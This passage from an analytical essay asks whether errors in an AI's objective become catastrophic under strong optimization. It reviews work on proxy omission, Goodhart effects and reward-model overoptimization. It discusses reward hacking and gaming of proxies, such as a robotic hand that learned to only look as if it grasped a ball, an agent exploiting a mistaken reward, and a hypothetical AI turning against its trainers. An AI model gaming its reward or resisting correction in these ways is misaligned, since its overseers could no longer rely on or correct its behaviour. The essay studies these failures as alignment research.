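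Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum as sharp as we like by a standard measure of curvature. Measuring flatness by volume doesn't solve the problem, because every minimum of a two-layer ReLU network with nonzero weights in both layers has infinite volume. Flatness depends on how we write the weights, even though the difference between two networks' predictions doesn't. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both flat and sharp networks can generalize perfectly on artificial tasks.

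Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. In their code, the sender and receiver share a finite list of networks, chosen so that every possible network predicts nearly the same as one on the list. Networks that occupy more of the space of possible weights get shorter code words, with a length of

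log(volume of all allowed weights / volume of the weights that predict nearly the same).

If ε is the increase in prediction error we allow, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller, where λ is the local learning coefficient. The number of bits needed to specify acceptable weights therefore grows as λ·log₂(1/ε), so halving ε adds about λ bits. In an ordinary model with d weights and a single best setting, λ is d/2. It is smaller if some combinations of weights can change without affecting the predictions.

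Urdshals and colleagues illustrate this with three models that have two weights each. In the ordinary model, λ is 1. If one weight has no effect, λ is 1/2, and a more complicated kind of redundancy lowers it to 1/4. For an ε of 1/256, the formula gives 8, 4 and 2 bits respectively. Curvature changes the volume only by a constant factor, so it matters less than redundancy when ε is small. This also answers part of the objection from rescaling, because multiplying one layer and dividing the next by the same number changes nearby volumes by a constant factor and leaves λ the same.

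To test the theory, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many stages of training. They looked for the coarsest rounding that raised the prediction loss by no more than 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was almost exactly linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98). Both the estimated λ and the fineness required rose during training, so the models became harder to compress.

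The close fit is encouraging, but it leaves out some stages of training. A loss increase of 0.5 raises perplexity by about 65%, while the theory describes very small increases. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that their estimates of λ depend on the settings of the estimation method and probably differ from the true values, which are unknown for large language models.

A network that represents a value can have this kind of tolerance and still be fragile under optimization, because prediction loss is an average over typical cases, while regret depends on the outcome the optimizer chooses. If rounding the weights changed only one rating, but that change ranked the worst outcome first, the network would still count as tolerant and compressible, yet a strong optimizer would choose that outcome.

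## What makes a value fragile: how its parts combine and what an objective leaves out

Suppose a value has ten parts, such as health, friendship and freedom, and a future scores 90% on each of them. If the value is the average of the ten scores, this future has 90% of the achievable value. If the value is their product, it has only about 35% (0.9^10). If nine parts are perfect and the tenth is missing, the average is still 90%, but the product is zero.

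In a program, the two rules differ by only a few characters, so the description length is almost the same.

### Sums and products

A product falls gradually as its parts fall short, unlike the value that was worth 1 near its target and 0 everywhere else. When n parts each fall short by a small amount e, the average loses e and the product loses roughly n·e, as long as n·e is small. With each part 1% short, the product loses 9.6% if there are ten parts and 63% if there are 100. To keep half the value with equal scores, each part has to score 87% if there are five parts and 99.3% if there are 100.

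If the parts of a value multiply, having more of them reduces its tolerance for error. Frankena's long list of human values would then be some evidence of fragility, because each item is another place to lose value. If the items are added instead, a longer list doesn't change the loss from a uniform shortfall, and it makes each item less important.

The figure of 35% also depends on how we measure value. Suppose we multiply the ten scores and then take the tenth root. This ranks all futures in exactly the same order as the plain product, so an optimizer that could choose any future for certain would choose the same one. But ten scores of 90% now give 90%, not 35%. (A missing part still gives zero.)

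*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines the value of a future by comparing gambles. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A future is worth 0.35 if a guarantee of it is as good as a 35% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. Anyone who accepts the plain product therefore has to prefer a 40% chance of the best feasible future, and a 60% chance of extinction, to a guarantee of a future that is 90% right in all ten respects (worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35). Many people would refuse that gamble, which suggests that their values aren't a plain product of ten parts, even if a missing part would be ruinous.

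### Fussy and easygoing views

In their essay for the research organization Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much of the achievable value humanity would get if it survived and became rich but made no special effort to find out what is best. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A moral view is "fussy" if very few likely futures are mostly great by its standards, for example fewer than 1%, and "easygoing" if many are.

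Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war, little suffering and a restored natural world. They argue that even this future could miss most of the achievable value. It might be far too small, if more happy lives make the world better. It might treat digital minds as property. Its people might be wrong about wellbeing. If only conscious experience matters, lives full of friendship and achievement could waste resources that would have supported far more bliss. But a universe of blissful machines would be nearly worthless if achievement and friendship matter in themselves. They say that on many of these questions, no choice is safe on every reasonable view.

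An essay in the collection *Better Futures* models the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, to explain how one flaw could remove so much of that value. With five factors, MacAskill (2025) reports in the collection, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034.

In the same model, the product of five factors is about 0.64 at the 99.99th percentile. A mostly great future has to reach half of that, 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures do, so the view is fussy. If we average the factors instead, the 99.99th percentile is about 0.92 and 62% of futures reach half of it, which makes the view easygoing.

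However, a fussy view can still tolerate errors, because fussiness concerns outcome width. In the model, a typical factor is only half as good as it could be, which is a large error. If an AI got each of the five factors wrong by 12%, the product would still be 0.53. The collection gives an example of six factors that average 0.78 but multiply to only 0.021. Nearly all of that loss comes from one factor of 0.03, since the other five alone multiply to 0.71.

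The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because positive factors never multiply to a negative number. A future full of torture would score slightly above extinction when it should score far below. Allowing negative factors doesn't help, because two negatives multiply to a positive, and a future that was both cruel and miserable could score better than one that was only cruel. Some errors must therefore do more harm than the model allows, and a better model would count bad things separately.

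### Which moral views are fussy

Moorhouse and MacAskill do count bad things when they classify moral views more systematically. They sort views by whether value has an upper limit and by how good and bad things combine:

| Type of view | What a mostly great future requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit, value proportional to resources | Most reachable resources, put to nearly the best use | Fussy |
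| Upper limit on the value of the whole universe | Practically the same | Fussy |
| Low limit on humanity's contribution, goods and bads limited separately | Almost no bads | Fussy |
| Low limit on humanity's contribution, bads subtracted from goods first | Clearly more good than bad | Easygoing |

If value is proportional to resources, scale alone makes the target hard to hit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence because it compares experiences within one human life, which is a poor guide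 to how much value other kinds of minds could produce from the same resources.

An upper limit on the value of the whole universe changes little, because the universe may contain so many other civilizations that humanity can add only a tiny fraction to the total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range, so value would still rise almost in proportion to what humanity adds.

A low limit on humanity's own contribution makes scale much less important. Suppose that x good star systems are worth x/(1 + x), which can never exceed 1. One good star system is worth half of the maximum, and 10^22 are worth almost all of it. If we apply the same formula to bad star systems and subtract the result, one bad star system removes half of the maximum. So a civilization of 10^22 star systems is worth only about 0.5 if one of them is bad, and about 0.33 if two are. If we instead subtract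 the number of bad star systems from the number of good ones before applying the formula, the civilization is worth almost 1 even when 40% of its star systems are bad.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find this last type of view implausible. On such a view, a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things would cancel out, making the future no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system would make it mostly great. They conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong. But having three fussy rows in the table doesn't make fussiness three times as likely, and the conclusion depends heavily on how strongly one feels about cases like this one. The classification also leaves out views on which some futures can't be compared.

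A view can be fussy even if it takes very few words to state. "Add up all the pleasure and subtract all the pain" fits on one line, and *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, uses this kind of utilitarianism to illustrate the views in the first row. We could also make a long value that is easygoing by giving every item on Frankena's list its own weight and putting the total into the formula that subtracts bads from goods first.

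Linear hedonism also shows that how much value an error destroys depends on where the error is. An AI that left 1% of the galaxies empty would lose about 1% of the value, but one that was wrong about which physical structures feel pleasure might lose all of it, because it would repeat the mistake in every galaxy. The one-line statement of the view doesn't specify which structures feel pleasure, or the other details that a utilitarian would have to settle before writing a program.

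### Aiming at a narrow target

A target can be narrow without being hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for them. Natural selection produced wings more than once without anyone aiming. A view of value is fussy if it implies that good futures are rare when nobody makes a special effort to reach them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay to *No Easy Eutopia*, uses the aircraft and wing examples to warn against inferring from fussiness that good futures are unlikely.

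Forethought doubts that reflection will lead people to the same moral view, and so to the same target. People's views may be close now only because they have done little moral reflection, just as two people who leave the same spot are still close after ten meters but could be very far apart after 100 miles. Rival moral views also agree most when nobody can optimize very hard. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases today. With much greater power, the first might want minds in undifferentiated bliss, and the second might consider such minds almost worthless.

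People who disagree could trade. If most people would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a minority wanted to fill the universe with happy minds, the minority could have all the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well between two groups that both value outcomes in proportion to the resources used, because each wants all the galaxies for a different purpose. Threats could also destroy much of the value, especially if bad things count for more than good ones.

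MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survived, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential. Arguments like these raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to 5–10%. These are personal judgments, but they show how much the possibility of aiming can matter.

### Leaving something out

If an AI's objective omits something people value, the rule for combining the parts of value determines how much overall value is lost when the omitted part falls short by a given amount. The rule doesn't explain why that part would fall short, since a robot that was told nothing about friendship might leave friendships alone.

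In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model people as valuing several features of the world, with more of any feature always being better. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, increasing one feature means reducing another. A robot is given a fixed proxy that includes only some of these features, and it keeps improving the world by that proxy for as long as it can.

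If the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted feature a little, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and score higher.

A very low level of one feature might still be tolerable, so their main theorem adds a condition on trade-offs. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if the features' values add up, each feature adds steadily less value per unit of resources as it grows, and the resources needed to increase a feature never shrink to almost nothing. Under this condition, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits a feature eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this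 result.

Here is an example with two goods. A robot divides ten units of resources between food and medicine, and its proxy mentions only food. The table shows the true value if it is the sum of the two amounts' logarithms (to base 2), and if it is the sum of their square roots:

| Food | Medicine | Sum of logarithms | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.17 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.64 | 4.47 |
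| 9 | 1 | 3.17 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −6.64 | 3.19 |

Both values rise at first, because the world started with too little food, and then they fall. With logarithms, the value falls without limit. The last step in the table adds 0.099 units of food and lowers that value by 6.63 units. With square roots, the value never falls below 3.16, which is 71% of the best possible.

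Both of these values are sums, so adding the parts together doesn't make it safe for an objective to leave one out. Adding the logarithms of the amounts ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the amounts. The danger depends on how bad things can get when one good runs out.

The number of goods matters too, but its effect depends on the value. Suppose there are 100 goods and the proxy omits one. With square roots, maximizing the proxy still achieves 99.5% of the possible value, so a longer list makes a single omission less harmful. With logarithms, the same omission can still do unlimited harm.

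Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is closer to the square roots. The designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community wellbeing. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome gives each a score of 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only two of them and neither of the others can fall below zero, the website ends with a total of about 14.1, which is a serious loss but leaves most of the value intact.

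So the theorem's conclusion that any omission can cause an arbitrarily large loss relies on the omitted feature's contribution to total value having no minimum, or a very low one. The theorem also applies however little the feature matters. If we multiplied the logarithm for medicine by 0.001, the amount of medicine would have to halve a thousand times to reduce the total by one unit. Running out of some real goods, such as breathable air, would be disastrous, while running out of others would only be disappointing.

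The harm also depends on the robot being able to change every feature and on the proxy staying fixed. If the robot must keep every omitted feature at its current level, any improvement in a suitably chosen proxy is a real improvement. This is hard in practice, since someone first has to work out what the omitted features are. People could also update the proxy as the world changes. For example, if they have one unit of food and nine of medicine, they should tell the robot to produce food, and when they have five of each, they should tell it to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates keep making things better if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly enough between updates, and doesn't interfere with people's ability to change its objective.

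An objective can also include something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can reach a highly rewarded goal through an intermediate state that is useful only as a means. After reaching the goal, the agent has to wait a very long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1,000 and the wait lasts 100,000 steps. An agent that pursues the goal then averages a reward of about 0.01 per step. If a faulty proxy also gives a reward of 50 for each step in the intermediate state, the agent does best under that proxy by staying there forever instead of going on to the goal.

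The paper presents this as a slight error with severe consequences. The error is slight compared with the reward for the goal, but it is 5,000 times the reward per step that the agent can get without exploiting it. A proxy that gave a reward of 0.001 for each step in the intermediate state would do no harm here. Whether a reward error is small depends partly on how often the agent can collect the mistaken reward.

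### Errors with light and heavy tails

A proxy can include every part of the true value and still misjudge each option by a random amount. The earlier results on Goodhart's law showed that whether harder selection helps depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems about the limit as selection gets harder. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and study the average V among options whose U exceeds a threshold t.

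If the errors have light enough tails and V has no upper limit, this average rises without limit as t increases. "Light enough" means that the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of an error above t. Normally distributed errors meet this condition. If their standard deviation is 1, an error above 5 has only a 0.3% chance of exceeding 6.

If the errors have heavy tails and V's tails are sufficiently lighter, extreme selection does no better than choosing at random, because the average V among the selected options falls back to the average for all options. For instance, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for every x above 1. An error that exceeds 1,000 will also exceed 1,001 about 99.8% of the time, so an extra point of true value hardly helps an option reach a very high score.

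A best-of-n calculation shows the difference. Suppose that half of n candidates are good (V = 1), the other half are worthless (V = 0), and we choose the candidate with the highest score. These are the chances of getting a good one:

| Candidates | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 84% |
| 10 | 86% | 69% |
| 100 | 94% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 50.1% |

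The choice comes down to the luckiest candidate in each group, the one with the largest error in its favor. The good candidate wins unless the worthless one's error is larger by more than 1. With normal errors, the largest errors in two big groups tend to be close together, and they get closer as the groups grow. With the heavy-tailed errors, the largest error among half a million candidates is typically in the hundreds, and so is the gap between the two groups' largest errors, so one point of real merit makes almost no difference. Exponentially distributed errors with an average of 1 are the boundary case between these two, and the chance of choosing a good candidate settles at about 73% as the number of candidates grows.

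Developers of language models often try to limit the harm from errors in a proxy by penalizing a model for departing from its original behavior. They measure the departure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large if the model often does things that used to be very unlikely. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails. In the example, an error above 1,000 happens by chance once in a million times. If a model made such errors happen once in 100 times, its average score would rise by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.12 bits. It could get the same increase by making errors above a million happen once in 100,000 times, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0002 bits. The average score can therefore rise by any amount while the KL divergence stays as small as we like, with no gain in true value.

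The proof shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. To see how large errors are in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of human judges. The scores of tens of thousands of texts looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring texts didn't find extreme scores. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

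Light tails guarantee good results only if the errors are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a true value that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right about options outside the range from −1 to 1, but its errors inside that range are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options should tend to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because options near the top of the range need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score, and that advantage grows as the required score rises. Their main point still stands, since the true value stops improving.

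A small change to the example makes strict selection harmful. If the errors affect only options worth between −2 and −1, the highest scores come from options worth about −1, which is worse than average. The true value and the errors both have light tails here, so Majka and El-Mhamdi's finding that dependence doesn't change the regime in light-tailed cases can't hold for every kind of dependence. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence also explains why other researchers have seen true quality fall when they optimized hard against reward models, even though the scores look light-tailed.

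## What experiments on AI systems show about each property

Language models provide evidence about both length and error tolerance. The evidence about length comes mainly from models' answers to questions about right and wrong. The evidence about error tolerance comes from experiments that optimize for a model's judgments with increasing strength.

### GPT-4 as a value specification

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that language models have made human values easier to specify than researchers at MIRI had expected. GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually followed the intended meaning of instructions rather than their literal wording. Barnett expected that people could soon ask a similar model how good or bad an outcome was and use its answers as a value specification about as accurate as an ordinary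 person's judgment.

His argument depends on GPT-4 stating its judgments when asked, because an AI that understood human values but lied about them or kept quiet would be useless as a specification. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about these values, or that MIRI thought AIs would never understand them.

The specification is very short for anyone who already has such a model. The question "How good would most people think this outcome is, from 0 to 100?" has 64 characters, or 512 bits at eight bits each. This description length is conditional on the model, whose weights take billions of bits and contain nearly all the information.

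Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers expected AI to understand ordinary language only shortly before it matched people at everything else, which would have been too late to help. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect the language abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early.

Barnett relies on everyday experience with GPT-4 rather than a test with a measured error rate, though he offered to bet on his prediction. Such experience can only show that the model judges as well as an average person on the cases people think to ask about. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more, since *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* refers only to the judgments that "you would make", and this is a fair reading of the essay. But if an optimizer used the model's ratings as its objective, it would search for outcomes that the model overrates, and a conversation with GPT-4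 can't show how many there are.

### A wish that takes no English

In a 2024 note to the essay, Yudkowsky separates what an AI has to want from what it can understand, and points out that the essay's main example is not an AI. It is an "Outcome Pump", a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user wants to save his mother from a burning building. The machine doesn't accept English, so he selects her body using a photograph and asks the machine to maximize her distance from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her into the air. The machine also has a button for users who regret a wish, and it makes any future in which they press it extremely unlikely. A burning beam kills the user before he can reach the button.

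The Outcome Pump has no model of people, so the wish has to be long enough to include everything that matters to the user. If we attached a language model to the machine, the wish could be the 64-character question. Yudkowsky and Barnett are therefore partly talking about different lengths, that of a wish made without a model of people and that of a wish made with one.

Even with the attachment, the machine wouldn't be safe, because it would select the future that the language model rates highest among all those that physics allows, including futures that the model rates highly by mistake. Similarly, asking for futures in which nobody presses the button failed because a dead user doesn't press it.

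### Knowing a value without pursuing it

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in their essay *AI is easy to control* that human values can't be very complex, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. Science can become too complicated for any one person to learn, since specialists divide it among themselves, but each person needs a full set of values. They therefore expected an AI to learn values early, before it could do anything very dangerous.

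The argument from childhood shows less than it seems to. Children are born with brains that already incline them to care about other people, so they have to learn only what evolution left out, and the length of that part is conditional on having a human brain. Something every child learns can also have a long description. Children pick up thousands of words in a few years, and a dictionary of those words would be long.

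Nate Soares of MIRI, who admitted he had only skimmed the essay, responded in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023). He wrote that nobody had ever disputed that an AI would be able to work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. He imagined training an AI to reproduce the thoughts of the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI might learn to think as von Neumann did, then use that thinking to realize that it isn't human, that strangers are trying to use it, and that it should find out what it really wants before helping them.

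Pope replied in the comments that he and Belrose hadn't confused knowing with caring. Their claim was about the order in which a network learns things and how easily its decisions can come to depend on them. They argued that if human values are easy both to learn and to connect to decisions, an AI will be aligned before it is powerful enough to destroy civilization. Pope also rejected using evolution to predict the results of training neural networks, because he thought the two processes work too differently.

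Researchers could in principle test Pope's claim by checking at many points in training whether a model's decisions depend on human values, and whether this dependence appears before the model gains dangerous abilities. Neither side of the exchange offered such measurements.

A value could also be short to specify and still hard to give to an AI. The 64-character question may define a value well enough, but asking it doesn't make an AI choose its actions based on the answer. Barnett quotes Soares as saying that most of the alignment problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. If Soares is right, shortening the specification solves only a small part of the problem.

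GPT-4's answers therefore support a short conditional description of ordinary human judgments. They leave error tolerance untested, because nothing was optimizing for them.

### A few thousand labels

Developers of language models optimize for a model's judgments when they train with a reward model, which is usually a language model with an extra output that scores responses. They train it on labels showing which of two responses a person preferred, then adjust another language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

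Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimization against a reward model can go before it does harm. Collecting enough human opinions would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of six billion weights, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true value. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. The proxies had between three million and three billion weights.

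This setup also puts an upper limit on the proxy's description length. Given the original language model, the training program and the pairs of responses, we could rebuild the proxy from its labels, each of which takes at most one bit because it answers a yes-or-no question. A proxy trained on 90,000 labels therefore takes at most about 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, to describe, even if its weights take up tens of billions of bits.

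With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Training once on four times as many labels improved the result substantially, but training four times on the same labels didn't improve it at all, so the proxies were limited by the information in the labels rather than by the amount of training.

Larger models needed almost as many labels as smaller ones before they started to improve, though they then improved faster. We might have expected them to need fewer, since they presumably know more already. Gao and colleagues warn that the result contradicts some of their other findings and may be peculiar to the setup. The labels also came from another network, whose preferences may be simpler than people's.

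### True scores that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues optimized for each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its responses get higher proxy scores. Both methods first raised the gold score and then lowered it, while the proxy score kept climbing.

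They measured the strength of optimization by how far the responses had moved from the original model's behavior. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The α term describes the early gains, and the β term describes the losses that eventually outweigh them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

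The best-of-n formula describes a symmetrical hill. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. Suppose that a proxy's best results come from 1,000 candidates. The formula then gives these results for other numbers of candidates:

| Candidates | Gain in gold score, as a share of the peak gain |
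|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 91% |
| 1 million | 78% |
| 1 billion | 32% |
| 1 trillion | −26% |

The decline is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse of a value with a sharp edge. Searching 60 times as many candidates as the number that gives the largest gain loses only 9% of that gain, and losing all of it takes about 50 billion candidates. Only the first four rows are within the range that Gao and colleagues tested. The formula must eventually fail as n grows, because best-of-n always returns a response the original model could have written, and the number of responses of limited length is finite.

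Proxies with more weights had a smaller β. If α stays the same, halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Using a larger language model to write the responses made less difference. A model with six billion weights started with better responses and so gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing KL divergence. The penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they caution that other training settings might change this result.

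The same pattern of decline appears even without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) treated GPT-4's judgments of the responses as their true value. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

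### Why the true score falls

If the errors were normally distributed and independent of the gold score, harder selection would still raise that score, though by less than it would without errors. Since the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must be of another kind.

Gao and colleagues suspect that strong optimization produces responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would learn to reward length. Optimization would then produce answers far longer than any the proxy learned from, at lengths where extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues had seen models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

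Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length, which changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but didn't reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. Similarly, when the user of the Outcome Pump forbids explosions, his mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck instead.

Collecting new labels during training is more promising, since they can cover the responses that the optimized model now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect without testing it. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up, ten rounds would let the model move ten times as far before its gold score peaked, and the peak would be ten times as high. They expect this estimate to fail when there are too many rounds. Still, it suggests that some of the harm comes from keeping the proxy fixed, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about a robot whose proxy omits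 some of what people value.

### A third of the labels reversed

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer and larger models. The gold model is a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. In the earlier experiment, the gold model and the proxies were all based on GPT-3, so they might have made the same mistakes. Using two model families reduces this risk.

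The gold model compared up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues then tested the proxies on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each.

Some runs used noisy labels, with chance influencing which response won. This reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The peak gold score still grew with the number of labels in roughly the same way, although the points fitted the curve less closely. The paper also proves that, in a simplified model with enough comparisons, this kind of noise doesn't change the maximum gain, apart from an error that becomes relatively small.

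This is a clear case of a long specification that tolerates errors. A third of the labels were wrong, which is a very large error when measured by counting wrong bits. But the noise reversed a label most often when the gold model scored the two responses almost equally, so most of the wrong labels concerned choices that mattered little. The errors were also independent, so they tended to cancel out. If labelers always preferred longer answers, far fewer labels might be wrong, but collecting more of them would reinforce the same mistake in the proxy.

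### Low average error and high regret

A reward model's error on a random sample of new comparisons may not predict the regret from optimizing for that model. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof of this by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. As data accumulate, the standard method of fitting a reward to comparisons approaches the true reward, but a policy optimized for the fitted reward can still fail. A pessimistic version of the method, which lowers the estimated reward of uncertain options, succeeds if the data cover the relevant options well enough.

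Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same average error on new comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, even if one was a large model trained on few labels and the other a small model trained on many. Their results for the best of 1,000 candidates weakly supported this, so average error seems to be some guide to regret when optimization is mild. It might stop being a guide when optimization is strong, because a thin spike like those in Cross and colleagues' theorem hardly changes a proxy's average error.

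Large errors can also be harmless. In their proofs, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that gives each response its expected true reward, given all the comparisons. This proxy may be wrong about every response, but optimizing harder for it never lowers the expected true reward, because whatever the optimizer picks is worth, on average, exactly what the proxy predicts. If the comparisons contain no information about a response, this proxy rates it as average, whereas a trained network might give it a very high score, the kind of overrating Buckman and colleagues warned about.

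### What more comparisons buy

The main result from Aouad and colleagues is that the peak gain grows in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, apart from a constant. Their theory assumes that each response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest. Nobody can use them to do better than picking the best of those 2M, which gives the limit

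gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit.

The returns diminish very quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%, so the returns diminish. But a curve proportional to log M explained 99.0%, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish the two curves for that proxy. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. The tests favored √(log M) for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the data are better evidence of slow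 growth than of the exact √(log M) formula.

The fit also supports the theory less than it seems to. The theory assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside the pair, but all the test prompts in the experiment were new, so the proxies could succeed only by generalizing from the responses they were trained on. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for generalization, but they don't measure generalization separately.

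The theory also doesn't explain why the true score eventually falls. It limits how much anyone can gain, and the proxy used in the proofs never does harm on average, however hard we optimize for it. The curve that Aouad and colleagues fit describes the height of each peak, not how steeply the true score falls after it.

### Sixteen bits of selection

The argument that a small error in an AI's objective would be catastrophic assumes much stronger optimization than any of these experiments use. Picking the best of 60,000 candidates is about 16 bits of selection, and picking the best of 8,192 is 13. By comparison, writing a 100-word answer by choosing each word freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 takes about 1,000 bits of selection, so 16 bits would cover fewer than two words.

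Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. This doesn't necessarily mean that reinforcement learning optimized more strongly. They point out that a model can change in many ways that increase KL divergence without affecting its score, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

The harm in these experiments was also limited to worse answers. None of the models could act on the world or gain anything by deceiving the reward model. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models were powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that were.

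The experiment also couldn't detect any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want, because it treated those scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More labels from the same viewers wouldn't have fixed this, because the viewers were rewarding the appearance.

The theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that each doubling of the number of comparisons supports between half a bit and one bit of additional useful selection. Making good use of 100 bits of selection would then take at least around 10^30 comparisons, which nobody could collect. This estimate depends on the theory's assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. Real judgments are related, since someone who learns that a person dislikes one insult can predict how that person will feel about thousands of others.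 The results on the 128 new prompts show that this kind of generalization works well enough for 13 bits of selection, but not whether it would still work for 100.

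## Does complexity of value make small errors in AI objectives catastrophic?

The argument that a slightly wrong objective would be catastrophic usually begins with the complexity of human values. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Human values take many bits to specify.
2. So any specification that people give an AI will contain errors.
3. Human values have low error tolerance, so strong optimization for a slightly wrong specification produces an outcome with almost no value.
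4. The AI will optimize strongly, and nobody will be able to correct it.
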